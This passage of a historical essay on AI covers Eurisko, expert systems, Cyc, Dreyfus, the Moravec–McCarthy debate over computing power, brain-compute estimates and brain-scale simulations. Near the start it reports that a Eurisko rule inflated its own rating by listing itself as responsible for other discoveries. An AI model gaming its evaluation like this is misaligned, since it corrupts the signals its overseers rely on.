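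Lenat therefore wrote a second program, Eurisko, that could work on its own rules. *EURISKO* describes how the program treated heuristics as concepts with slots of their own, so that one heuristic could modify another. Its best-known success was in *Traveller*, a game in which players design a fleet of spaceships and fight with it. The journalist George Johnson reports that Eurisko easily won the 1981 tournament with a fleet based on principles it had discovered itself, "with some help" from Lenat. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit and the program 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone. His help included weeding out bad rules. One rule had earned a high rating by adding its own name to the list of rules responsible for other valuable discoveries.

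Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, explained AM's success differently. AM stored each mathematical concept as a short piece of code in the programming language Lisp, and made new concepts by changing that code slightly. Lisp is closely related to mathematics, so a small change to the code for one mathematical idea often gives another. For example, the code that tests whether two lists are equal compares their first items and then does the same for the rest. Without the comparison of items, the code tests whether the lists have the same length, which is a first step towards the idea of number.

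Lisp did not suit heuristics the way it suited mathematics. The code for a heuristic was longer, and small changes to it almost always produced something useless or worse. Lenat and Brown had to design a new language for heuristics before small changes often gave sensible results. So AM had relied on more than its 250 rules. Much of the mathematical knowledge it needed was already in Lisp, and nobody noticed this until the same approach failed elsewhere.

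Other researchers learned less from AM than they could have. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called it a methodological failure because nobody had done follow-up studies of why it succeeded and failed. Haase was kinder to Lenat, noting that most AI projects were never re-examined after their brief fame.

### Supplying the knowledge by hand

In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat described heuristics as "compiled hindsight". If that is right, a program with no experience of a subject cannot make good heuristics for it, and somebody has to supply the experience or the rules. Edward Feigenbaum had come to a similar conclusion through Dendral, the chemistry program whose success depended on chemists' knowledge.

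Researchers tested this idea by building expert systems in a wide range of subjects. MYCIN, developed at Stanford in the 1970s, used several hundred rules to recommend treatment for serious infections. In a blinded 1979 evaluation, specialists judged 65% of its recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of the Stanford medical faculty. The Stanford group also removed the medical rules and kept the simple procedure that applied them. With new rules, the same procedure could interpret lung function tests. This is close to a controlled experiment, since the method stayed the same and the program's competence changed with its knowledge.

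Businesses found such programs valuable, though none of them was general. By 1986, according to figures Muehlhauser quotes, a system called R1 was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by helping to configure computer orders. DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development. Some AI researchers doubted that better ideas about knowledge explained the boom. In 1984 *Fortune* reported that Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank thought the systems relied largely on twenty-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical.

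In a 1987 paper, Lenat and Feigenbaum attributed this to expert systems' narrow knowledge. They argued that a program in an unexpected situation has to fall back on more general knowledge or find an analogy in a distant subject, and an expert system has no knowledge of either kind. They also argued that people and programs learn at the edge of what they already know, so a program that knows little learns slowly. They therefore proposed that people write down common knowledge by hand until the program knew enough to learn the rest by reading.

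Lenat had already begun Cyc in 1984, at a research consortium that American companies had formed in response to Japan's plan to build intelligent computers. The project aimed to write down common sense in a logical language, including facts so obvious that encyclopaedias omit them, such as that a person who dies stays dead. In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need about 250,000 rules. By 2025, when Yuxi Liu published a critical history of the project, it had about 30 million assertions and had taken some 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Many of the assertions are simple facts rather than rules, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but Lenat's estimate was clearly far too low.

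Cyc had commercial and government customers, but it never became able to learn most things by reading, and it did not become generally intelligent. Lenat defended the approach until he died in 2023. In a paper that year, he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that Cyc could show its reasoning step by step and that language models, which were fluent but unreliable, would benefit from a similar ability. They also described more than a thousand specialised reasoning modules, which Cyc needed because general-purpose reasoning was too slow. The need for these modules counts against Lenat and Feigenbaum's conjecture that AI already had all the reasoning methods it needed, since the combinatorial explosion remained even with 30 million assertions.

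Cyc is strong evidence against writing the knowledge by hand, but much weaker evidence against the knowledge view. People may be unable to write down most of what they know, and a program might acquire it another way.

### Dreyfus's critique

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had foreseen much of this in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. He observed that work on games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had in each case begun with a quick success and then slowed. Researchers took the early successes as first steps towards intelligence. Dreyfus compared these researchers to alchemists, whose real successes with chemicals brought them no closer to making gold.

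His explanation was that people don't solve such problems by running through alternatives. A chess player notices that one part of the board looks promising before examining any move. Someone who hears an ambiguous sentence usually understands it from the context without considering the other meanings. People can also tell what is essential in a problem, and can recognise a face without a list of its features. Programs of the day could only try alternatives according to rules, and somebody had to decide beforehand what was relevant. Somebody would still have to decide that if more rules of the same kind were added.

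This is a good description of GPS, whose designers specified which differences mattered. Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus's criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Armstrong and colleagues call Dreyfus's work very prescient, and add that by all reasonable measures the Dartmouth organisers' predictions should have been more reliable than his. They think he could have improved AI research if he had been less antagonistic towards researchers.

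Dreyfus was much less accurate about chess. He emphasized how badly the programs played, including one that had lost to a ten-year-old novice. In 1967 he lost a game to Mac Hack, a program Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT, which delighted AI researchers. He could fairly reply that he had described the programs of 1965 and had not ruled out better ones. But he had also argued, wrongly, that playing well depends on the human ability to pick out the promising part of the board. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second.

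The combinatorial explosion did not stop Deep Blue, because a chess program doesn't have to search to the end of the game. It can look some moves ahead and estimate who is winning. It can also use alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that cannot affect the choice and in the best case lets the program look twice as far ahead with the same amount of computation. Both techniques depend on exact rules and a usable way of scoring positions. Ordinary conversation has neither, and Dreyfus's argument held up much better there.

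AI researchers gave Dreyfus few serious replies. Seymour Papert of MIT published a long one in 1968, subtitled *A Budget of Fallacies*, but Muehlhauser found that the field mostly ignored Dreyfus and that those who did respond often misrepresented him. Dreyfus's careless writing made him easier to misrepresent. He often said that something was impossible for a digital computer when he meant one programmed by the methods of the time. Most of his argument doesn't apply to neural networks, which digital computers can also run and which don't need anyone to write down the relevant features.

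### Which version of the few-methods view failed

The programs are strong evidence against the version of the view in which a few hand-written methods with little knowledge would produce general intelligence on the computers of the time. GPS, the theorem provers and AM used quite different methods, but each did well on problems that people had prepared for it and failed when the problems grew or the subject changed. McCarthy could still say that these were the wrong methods, but able people had looked for the right ones for a quarter of a century without finding them.

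The same programs are hardly evidence about what a few methods of learning could do on much larger computers. AM learned in a sense, but only from its own examples, and GPS and most expert systems did not learn from data. Learning programs existed, but only on a very small scale. Lighthill reported that programs which learned to recognise words from more and more speakers seemed feasible only for tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits, and that nobody considered learning applicable to computer chess. McCarthy replied that most AI researchers wanted more progress on representing knowledge before they expected much from programs that acquired it automatically. That was a reasonable order of work in 1973, but it was a judgement about strategy, and nobody could test the alternative on a large scale. Lighthill also thought that machine recognition of handwritten characters was completely out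 of reach, but by 1998 neural networks that had learned from examples were reading several million cheques a day.

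## Were the computers too small, or were ideas missing?

Hans Moravec, a graduate student working on computer vision at Stanford in the 1970s, blamed AI's disappointments on its computers, while his adviser, John McCarthy, blamed a shortage of ideas. Moravec wrote that McCarthy founded the Stanford AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade (quoted in Open Philanthropy 2016). By December 1972, however, McCarthy thought that AI needed at least one major stroke of genius.

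Moravec dated his essay *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* 12 May 1976. McCarthy's written comments, about a page long, are dated 17 days later.

### Moravec's case for bigger machines

Moravec first argued from animals that intelligence can't be extremely hard to produce, because evolution did it several times. Octopuses' ancestors separated from ours before either had a real brain, so their large brains and camera-like eyes evolved independently. Moravec described a film in which an octopus finds a lobster sealed in a fishbowl. After many failures, it grips the bowl with three arms, pulls out the cork with another, and eats the lobster. Birds also became clever independently. This is suggestive, but his examples are mostly anecdotes about animals well short of human intelligence. An octopus also has only about half a billion neurons, so its example doesn't suggest that solving problems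 takes an enormous brain.

Moravec had a better argument about the effort of design. Suppose that a device has 30 parts and each part can take two forms. Finding the best combination could mean testing 2³⁰ designs, or about a billion. A designer who settles five parts at a time tests 32 combinations in each of six stages, or 192 in all, plus some planning of how the stages fit together. The result will probably be bigger and less efficient than the best design, but it takes far less work to find. Moravec thought that evolution had worked in this way, making cells out of molecules and organs out of cells. He therefore accepted that something much smaller than a brain could probably do the same job, but it would be much harder to find. Researchers with small computers had no choice but to look for it, so he wanted to give them a machine made of many linked processors.

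Moravec also complained that many of the most influential people in AI wanted it to resemble theoretical physics, in which somebody discovers the laws and the rest is easy. He thought this was partly snobbery, and asked where space travel would be if rocket engineers had looked for universal laws of rocket construction before building any rockets. McCarthy did hold something like the view Moravec was attacking. In a memorandum of the previous year, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1975), he compared AI to genetics before the breakthrough over DNA. Rocket engineers needed more powerful engines and many trials, whereas geneticists needed a discovery. (Even that discovery depended on good X-ray photographs, so the comparison doesn't entirely favour McCarthy.)

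### McCarthy's reply

In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy doubted that even a billion-fold increase in computing power would be enough without new ideas. He thought good programs could give the computers of 1976 human-level intelligence "and perhaps human-level vision", which was Moravec's subject. But he conceded that the shortest path might well include Moravec's million-fold increase.

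These statements are consistent, since a computer can be big enough to run a program but too small to help anyone discover it. Still, the concession gave Moravec most of the case he needed for spending money on faster computers.

McCarthy's best objection was to Moravec's claim that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems and lacked only the machines to run them. McCarthy called this "simply false" and argued from Moravec's own figures. Moravec had estimated that the human visual system applies about a thousand simple operations to each image, such as picking out edges. A PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, took 160 seconds to apply one such operation to a picture of a million points. Fully analyzing one picture should therefore take 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, and a newer model would need only nine hours. Moravec had already used several times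 that much computer time, so if he knew a brute-force solution, he could have demonstrated it on a single picture.

Moravec does not seem to have answered this directly. He kept the sentence about brute-force solutions in a less technical version of the essay, which he was still revising in 1978, but his description there of his own work contains a partial answer. He was writing programs to steer a vehicle around obstacles with a television camera. The programs took several minutes to process each picture, and he often needed tens of pictures to tell whether a change had improved anything, so a single test took hours. Many promising ideas would have made the program another ten or a hundred times slower, so he couldn't reasonably try them.

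By McCarthy's arithmetic, a PDP-10 would have taken almost eight weeks to test a thousand operations on thirty pictures. A researcher might put up with that to demonstrate a method that already worked, but it would be far too slow for finding out which thousand operations to use. Nobody had the solution, as McCarthy said, but Moravec was right that his computer made it very hard to look for one.

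### What McCarthy thought was missing

McCarthy's 1975 memorandum attributed the slow progress mainly to wrong or inadequate ideas about method. He wanted researchers to separate two problems. The epistemological problem was what a program must know about the world and how people can express that knowledge. The heuristic problem was how to search for an answer. He thought researchers should concentrate on the epistemological problem first, but admitted that he hadn't persuaded many others.

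McCarthy also regarded vision as mostly separable from the main problem of AI. Moravec's strongest evidence came from vision, which is probably why their exchange settled so little.

McCarthy gave a good example of a missing idea in *Artificial Intelligence*, his 1978 draft of an article for *Collier's Encyclopedia*. A chess master had written a program that considered seven moves, seven replies to each, and so on to a depth of four, without noticing that most of the 2,401 final positions were unnecessary. Once the program finds one reply that refutes a move, it can skip the other replies. Alpha-beta pruning uses this idea, and in the best case it reduces the 2,401 positions to 97. At a depth of eight, it reduces nearly 5.8 million positions to about 4,800, which helps as much as using a computer 1,200 times faster.

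McCarthy joked that every human chess player uses alpha-beta pruning without necessarily realising it. He thought programs probably lacked other features of human play that would seem just as obvious once somebody pointed them out. The example shows that people can use a powerful method for years without being able to describe it, but not that enough such methods exist to make up for computers being a million times too slow. Deep Blue used alpha-beta pruning and still had to search an enormous number of positions.

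McCarthy's best-known answer to how many ideas AI was missing was a joke. According to Guillén Torres, in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, he said in 1978 that AI needed 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays and the funding of 0.3 Manhattan Projects. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, remembered the requirement as two Newtons and three Einsteins, so McCarthy may have told the joke in several forms. The exact numbers matter little, but the emphasis on scientific genius over money fits what he wrote elsewhere. Guillén Torres treats the remark as a resigned admission late in McCarthy's research career, but McCarthy had been writing about missing strokes of genius since at least 1972.

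### How much computing does a brain do?

Moravec made three main estimates over about twenty years, each higher than the one before. For the earliest, he counted switching operations. He assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not firing, and each able to change about once a millisecond. That allows 40 trillion changes a second, each worth one bit of information. He rated the PDP-10 in the same units, from the number of different states its instructions could reach, and got about 8.5 million bits a second. The brain's rate was therefore a few million times the PDP-10's, which he rounded to a million. A PDP-10 carried out roughly a million instructions a second, so a million of them would do about 10¹² operations a second, the figure he gave in 2004.

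This estimate could be too low or too high. A neuron may do far more than switch on and off, since it has thousands of connections that can each change in strength. But most neurons fire much less often than a thousand times a second. By Moravec's own measure, a perfectly predictable device does no computing, so a neuron that is nearly always silent should count for much less than he assumed.

In the mid-1980s he started again from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Researchers understood it fairly well, and robot vision programs did a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, set out the calculation:

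1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. Each reports edges or movement in one patch of the image.
2. A program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement, so a million detections take 100 million instructions.
3. The retina processes about ten images a second. That makes 10⁹ instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.

The calculation assumes that the retina mostly detects edges and movement, and that the programs of the day were about as efficient as possible. The figure is too low if the retina does other things as well, and ten times too high if a more efficient program could do the job in ten instructions.

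In the 1980s, Moravec scaled his estimate for the retina up to the whole brain by the number of neurons and arrived at 10¹³ operations a second. This assumes that a neuron elsewhere in the brain does about as much useful work as one in the retina. His 1998 chapter gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a thousand times as many, which would give only 10¹². He must have used different counts in the 1980s or made some further allowance.

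In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. He took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 100 million MIPS. The Foresight Institute's *early retirement how soon* quotes another version, in which he compared weights and estimated that the brain was about 75,000 times as heavy as the retina's processing circuitry.

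Scaling by volume assumes that each cubic millimetre of brain does the same amount of computing, and there are good reasons to doubt this. Large neurons may be large only because they have to send signals further. The cerebellum holds about four-fifths of the brain's neurons in about a tenth of its weight, so it dominates an estimate based on the number of neurons but hardly affects one based on volume. Moravec also underestimated the size of the retina. He described it as less than a centimetre square, but anatomists put the human retina at about eleven square centimetres. If it is typically a quarter of a millimetre thick, the brain is only about 5,000 times as large as the retina, and the same method gives about 5 × 10¹², less than his estimate from the 1980s.

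The level of detail matters even more. Moravec noted that 10¹⁴ operations a second leaves only a thousand for each neuron, which is probably too few to simulate a real one. His figure was for efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. By contrast, an online discussion, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, quotes a 1985 *Byte* magazine article by John Stevens on detailed simulation. Stevens estimated that a Cray supercomputer would need at least several minutes to simulate a hundredth of a second of one retinal nerve cell's activity. If "several" means three, simulating that cell in real time would take 18,000 Crays, and simulating ten million such cells would take 180 billion. Moravec's estimate of 1,000 MIPS for the entire retina would take about ten Crays. The two estimates are compatible because Stevens wanted to reproduce the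 cell's inner workings and Moravec wanted only its results.

Moravec tried to check his estimate against chess. Deep Blue's special-purpose chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about 1/30 of his figure for the brain. Moravec thought Garry Kasparov, the champion Deep Blue beat, could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, and concluded that the result supported his estimate. The check is weak because nobody knows how efficiently Kasparov's brain plays chess. If the efficiency were 1/3,000, the same match would support an estimate a hundred times higher.

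The most thorough later estimate is a 2020 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith for Open Philanthropy. One of his methods starts from the signals that pass between neurons. He assumed the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections, each passing on a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second, and allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal. Multiplying these gives a range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. He added that the right software might be very hard to create, which is consistent with McCarthy's view.

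### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Researchers' computers fell far short of all these figures. The table treats one instruction as one FLOP.

| Estimate of the brain | Operations per second | Times more than a 1-MIPS computer |
|---|---|---|
| Switching count, 1970s | 10¹² | 1 million |
| Retina scaled by neurons, 1980s | 10¹³ | 10 million |
| Retina scaled by volume, 1990s | 10¹⁴ | 100 million |
| Carlsmith's central estimate, 2020 | 10¹⁵ | 1 billion |
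| Carlsmith's range from signals | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 10 million to 100 billion |

According to Moravec, AI programs stayed near 1 MIPS for thirty years because researchers used ever cheaper machines. In the mid-1960s, generous defence funding gave them access to $10 million computers. They worked on $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 machines in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the end of that decade. Chess was the main visible exception, because computer companies wanted the prestige. Even the largest scientific computers of the mid-1970s were only about a hundred times as fast as a PDP-10.

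One PDP-10 user often had much less than 1 MIPS. Moravec calculated that sharing the machine reduced its useful power about tenfold. Writing in a convenient programming language reduced it by another factor of ten, and running a program through an interpreter could reduce it by a further factor of ten.

The plateau in Moravec's later figures means that the period up to 1990 was not a test of what faster computers could do. In 1976 he wrote that computers had improved tenfold every five years while the results remained embarrassingly sparse. That would be good evidence that speed wasn't the problem if AI programs had received the extra power, but on his later figures most of them never did.

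Memory was also short. Moravec estimated that the brain's connections store about 100 million megabytes, at one byte per connection. A PDP-10's main memory held a little over one megabyte. A researcher can let a slow program run longer, as McCarthy suggested, but a program that needs far more memory than the machine has may not run at all, or may spend nearly all its time fetching data from disks.

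Results improved quickly once computers became more powerful. Personal computers provided 10 MIPS by 1993 and over 100 by 1997, and Moravec noted that machines were suddenly reading text, recognising speech and driving themselves across the country. The timing fits his view, but it can't separate the effect of more power from that of new methods, because both had changed. He observed that robot programs had once been precise hand-written code, but that by 1998 most of their content came from learning by example.

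### Why the gap showed in vision and not in reasoning

Computers were far less powerful than the brain, but many able people thought they were fast enough. Moravec thought this depended on which problems people worked on. The brain has evolved for seeing over hundreds of millions of years, and a large part of it does little else. Arithmetic and formal logic are recent inventions, and people do them with a brain that evolved for other purposes. He estimated that a person doing general calculation manages less than a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one instruction a second. A 1-MIPS computer is therefore more than a million times faster than a person at arithmetic, even if it is 100 million times less powerful than a brain.

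In 1970, computers already did algebra faster than any person, so researchers who wrote algebra programs naturally blamed any remaining failures on the programming. Vision researchers, meanwhile, waited several minutes for a computer to process one picture.

The problems also differ in size. A camera delivers a million pixels many times a second, whereas a logic puzzle may contain a few dozen symbols. By the time a puzzle reaches the program, a person has already looked at the situation, decided what matters and written it down. Moravec suspected that this preparation was most of the work of solving a problem, and that everyday reasoning depends on it too, but he had no estimate for common sense comparable to his calculation for the retina.

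### Could anyone have found the ideas without the machines?

A brain's operation count need not be the minimum for intelligence. For example, an estimate of the computing power needed for long division based on the brain's 10¹⁴ operations a second would be too high by a factor of about 100 trillion. McCarthy made the general point in his comments, writing that evolution could not reach every possible design. Moravec agreed. In 2000 he allowed that programs with humanlike intelligence might be possible on existing computers, but thought that devising them might take geniuses lifetimes, or might even be beyond human ability. By then the two men disagreed more about the quickest way to create such programs than about whether they were possible.

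McCarthy's expectation that understanding would replace computation has not held up well. In 2007 he called the weakness of computers at the board game Go scandalous. He thought the programs lacked a mechanism that people use, which is to divide a position into parts, analyse each one, and then consider how they interact. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its programmers had trained neural networks on millions of positions and combined them with search, using far more computation than earlier programs had, and had not written in the mechanism McCarthy described. This did require new ideas, so the result only partly supports Moravec, but they were ideas about how to use a great deal of computing power. In slides for a 2004 talk, McCarthy had said that neither another thousand-fold increase in speed nor bigger neural networks would bring human-level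 AI. He was right that speed alone would not be enough, but he badly underestimated bigger networks.

His view also implies that if a missing idea is the only obstacle, computers may become much faster than they need to be before anyone has it. The Foresight Institute's essay describes this possibility, with somebody discovering the "secret sauce" when enough computing power to match a person is already cheap and plentiful. Progress would then be very slow for a long time and very fast after the discovery.

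The strongest reason to side with Moravec is that some ideas look worthless on a small computer. Suppose a learning method does nothing impressive until it has performed 10¹⁵ operations, which would take a 1-MIPS computer almost 32 years. A researcher who tried it for a week would see it fail and reasonably give it up, even if it was the right method. Alpha-beta pruning, by contrast, saves work even in a tiny search, and people found it on the machines of the 1950s.

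## When did anyone first try to build a system as large as a brain?

The surest way to find out whether an idea works on a huge computer is to build the computer and try the idea on it. Defenders of the hardware view can argue that nobody seriously tried to build a system as large as a brain before the 1990s or 2000s, so the earlier failures show very little. Whether they are right depends on how one measures size.

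### What counts as brain-sized

A system could match the brain in operations per second, number of simulated neurons, number of trained connections, or training compute.

The earliest dates come from counting operations per second. In December 1996 a computer for Sandia National Laboratories passed a trillion (10¹²) operations a second, Moravec's 1970s estimate for the brain. Japan's Earth Simulator passed 10¹³ in 2002, Blue Gene/L at Livermore passed 10¹⁴ in 2005, and Roadrunner at Los Alamos passed 10¹⁵ in 2008. The Earth Simulator modelled the climate, and the other three belonged to American nuclear weapons laboratories. AI researchers worked on far smaller machines. Moravec noted in 2004 that several supercomputers could do more than 10 trillion operations a second, but roboticists couldn't use them. Seegrid, a company he had co-founded, was steering its vehicles with about a billion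 operations a second, which he compared to the brainpower of a guppy.

The other measures are more informative than computer speed, because a fast computer is not an attempt to build anything like a brain. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and at least 100 trillion connections. However, a simulated neuron can be anything from one simple equation to a branching tree of compartments, and a network with random connections takes as much computation to run as one that has learned something. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain does about 6 × 10²³ FLOP in its first twenty years, a total that can be compared with training compute.

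### Networks that stayed small

Minsky built one of the first neural network machines in 1951, as a graduate student, with a few thousand dollars from the US Navy. It had 40 artificial neurons and nearly 300 vacuum tubes, and simulated a rat finding its way through a maze. *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* (Liu, 2024) quotes Minsky's explanation of why he stopped. He had hoped that a big enough random network might, by luck, become able to imagine things. Eventually he decided that either the idea was bad or "it would take thousands or millions of neurons to make it work", and he couldn't afford to build that.

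By 1981, when Minsky said this, he had long been a prominent critic of neural networks, so he may have remembered the decision as simpler than it was. But the hardware obstacle was real. At the same number of tubes per neuron, a million neurons would have needed about 7.5 million tubes. ENIAC, the giant American computer of the 1940s, had about 18,000.

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, got further with a machine that learned to classify simple patterns. *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) describes 400 light sensors in a 20-by-20 grid, 512 "association units" and eight units that gave the answer. Random wiring joined the sensors to the association units, each of which switched on when its combined signal was strong enough. Each active unit then sent on a voltage set by a dial, and the sum of these voltages determined the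 answer. Small electric motors corrected mistakes by turning the dials of the active units. Even at full voltage, a motor turned its dial only about a sixteenth of a revolution per minute.

The Mark I therefore had 512 trainable numbers, while the brain has about 200 billion times as many connections. Adding more would have been laborious because people plugged in the random wiring by hand, following a list printed by an IBM 704. The manual advised against changing the wiring often because the sockets wore out and could snap off.

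Rosenblatt's group at Cornell University then built a larger machine for speech, called Tobermory after a talking cat in a story by Saki. *System and Circuit Designs for the Tobermory Perceptron* (Nagy, 1963) describes how 45 audio filters and a set of delay circuits converted up to two seconds of sound into a pattern of 1,600 bits. A thousand association units responded to parts of this pattern, and 12,000 adjustable weights, stored in magnetic cores, linked them to 12 output units. According to the 1971 *Final Summary Report on Contract Nonr 401-40* from Cornell's Cognitive Systems Research Program, Tobermory could distinguish arbitrary pairs of spoken syllables and did reasonably well with new speakers.

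Tobermory had 23 times as many trainable numbers as the Mark I, but the brain had about eight billion times as many as Tobermory. Theorists in Rosenblatt's group considered larger systems and calculated that randomly organised networks could match the human brain's memory for sequences of patterns, but nobody could build one that large. The group ran short of money, according to Liu, and Rosenblatt died in 1971.

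The size of trained networks then hardly changed for years. Liu puts the networks of about 1985 at around 10,000 parameters, slightly fewer than Tobermory had. Peter Norvig, later a director of research at Google, tried neural networks as a graduate student at Berkeley in the early 1980s. He and his friends gave their network its first real problem and let it run overnight, then for another day. It still hadn't settled on a solution, so they went back to programs based on hand-written knowledge.

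### A million processors, and who might have paid for them

In 1974 Moravec proposed building a brain-sized computer by joining a million single-chip computers of the kind Intel was now selling. He noted that the price of a transistor had fallen a hundredfold every decade, from $100 in 1950 to one cent in 1970. He thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build the machine in about ten years for a few billion dollars, and that researchers could use it to evolve the algorithms as it grew.

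Nobody funded a system as large as a brain. *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (Moravec, 1978) estimated that building one from existing supercomputers would take 10,000 of them and cost $100 billion, which Moravec called "an offer easily refused." He still thought that an effort like that of the weapons laboratories could produce a single machine that was powerful enough in about twenty years. His hardware forecast was good, since Sandia's computer reached a trillion operations a second in 1996, but by then he had raised his estimate of the brain's computing power a hundredfold.

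The million chips would have had too little computing power by that later estimate, and their memory would have been an even bigger problem. A typical microprocessor of 1974 could address 64 kilobytes, so a million of them would have held about 65 gigabytes, roughly 1/1,500 of what Moravec later estimated the brain's connections store. The project might still have taught researchers a lot, because it would have given them about a million times the computing power they were used to.

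Two projects in the 1980s got substantial money for parallel computers meant for AI. Danny Hillis designed the Connection Machine at MIT and founded a company, Thinking Machines, to build it, with support from DARPA, the American military's research agency. He wanted it to search a large network of common-sense facts by giving each fact its own small processor. The first model, finished in the mid-1980s, had 65,536 processors that each handled one bit at a time, and 32 megabytes of memory in all. It ran at roughly 1,000 MIPS, the speed Moravec thought a computer needed to match one retina. Customers used the later models mostly for physics, geology and searching text, and the company went bankrupt in 1994.

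Japan's Fifth Generation project ran from 1982 to 1992 and cost the government about 54 billion yen, or several hundred million dollars. It aimed to build computers that reasoned by logic over large stores of knowledge and conversed in ordinary language. Its planners wanted a speed of 100 million to a billion logical inferences a second. They counted each inference as 100 to 1,000 ordinary instructions, so the target was at most 10¹² instructions a second. The largest machine had 512 processors. The engineers produced working parallel computers and a good deal of software, but nothing that could converse freely or reason about everyday matters.

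The Fifth Generation project was a serious attempt at AI, but its designers didn't think they needed a machine the size of a brain. They expected intelligence to come mostly from logic and knowledge. Its failure is evidence about those methods, but provides little evidence about the importance of size.

### The first projects to aim at a brain

In 1993 Hugo de Garis, a researcher at the ATR laboratory in Kyoto, set out to build an artificial brain with a billion neurons, about 1% of the human number, by 2001. He planned to evolve small networks of around a thousand neurons each by trial and error, and have people connect tens of thousands of them. An American engineer, Michael Korkin, built special hardware that could in principle run about 75 million neurons fast enough to control a robot kitten. De Garis's team evolved individual networks for small tasks, such as producing a required signal,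 but never assembled a working brain. The project ended when his next employer, the Belgian laboratory Starlab, went bankrupt in 2001.

Blue Brain, which the neuroscientist Henry Markram started in Lausanne with IBM in 2005, had far more money and a different purpose. Markram wanted to reproduce real brain tissue in detail, beginning with a column of about 10,000 neurons from a rat's cortex. In 2009 he said a full human brain was possible within ten years. By 2015 his team had published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons and 37 million connections. It reproduced several activity patterns that experimenters had seen in real tissue, but it was not designed to perform tasks and could not do so.

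At IBM, Dharmendra Modha's group took the opposite approach and simulated enormous numbers of very simple neurons. DARPA funded the work as a step toward brain-like chips. In 2009 the group simulated 1.6 billion neurons, which *CORTEX* (2024), a paper on a later simulator, describes as cat-scale. The connections could change in strength according to a rule taken from biology, but nobody trained the network to do anything useful. Markram wrote to IBM's chief technology officer and called the announcement a hoax, because the simulated cells were so much simpler than real ones. He had a point about biology, but it isn't obvious that the missing detail mattered for intelligence.

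IBM's group went much further in 2012, when it simulated 530 billion simple neurons with 137 trillion connections on Sequoia, then one of the world's fastest computers. That is six times as many neurons as a person has. The group was testing how large a simulation it could run, and the network did no task. A prototype chip from the same programme, with only 256 neurons, could play the video game *Pong*.

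The Human Brain Project was the most expensive of these efforts. The European Union chose it in 2013 as a ten-year project with a planned budget of about €1 billion, and Markram's hope of simulating a human brain was central to the proposal. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed a letter attacking its aims and management. Markram lost control of it the next year, and the project turned towards brain atlases, shared software and brain-like computers. One of these computers, in Manchester, had a million processor cores by 2018. Its designers intended it to run a billion simple neurons in real time, but its best-known test simulated a patch of cortex with about 80,000. Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, writes that the project largely fell flat. That is a fair verdict on the original goal, though the atlases and software are useful to neuroscientists.

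### Human-sized simulations

The largest simulations since 2024 have as many neurons as a person. The table compares them with the earlier ones.

| Simulation | Neurons | Connections | Speed compared with real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain, 2015 | 31,000 | 37 million | About 300 times slower for an earlier, smaller version |
| IBM, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 9 trillion | About 640 times slower at one spike per neuron per second |
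| IBM, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | About 1,540 times slower |
| Digital Brain, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Not given here |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | About 32 times slower |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Not published |

The Digital Brain, a Chinese project, matched the signals that scanners record from a resting human brain, and its network also responded to input in a simple visual task. The mouse simulation is much smaller but more detailed, since it models each neuron as a tree of interacting parts. According to the Allen Institute (2025), it is meant to let researchers watch how damage from diseases such as Alzheimer's or epilepsy spreads. The figure for its speed comes from a blog post, *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025).

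News reports have sometimes overstated the results. Tangermann reports that a German team had shown that a network with the human cortex's 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections could run on the supercomputer JUPITER, but *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) only projects this. The team ran networks on up to 1,024 GPUs, enough for about 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion connections. To estimate the memory and set-up time for larger networks, it had four GPUs build their share of a network without building the rest.

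*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest simulation of all. The researchers used brain scans to decide how many neurons to put in each region and how strongly to connect the regions, then ran the simulation on 11.2 million processor cores. It sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 24 times Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. This was only about 1% of the computer's rated speed, because such a simulation consists largely of fetching scattered data and sending tiny messages.

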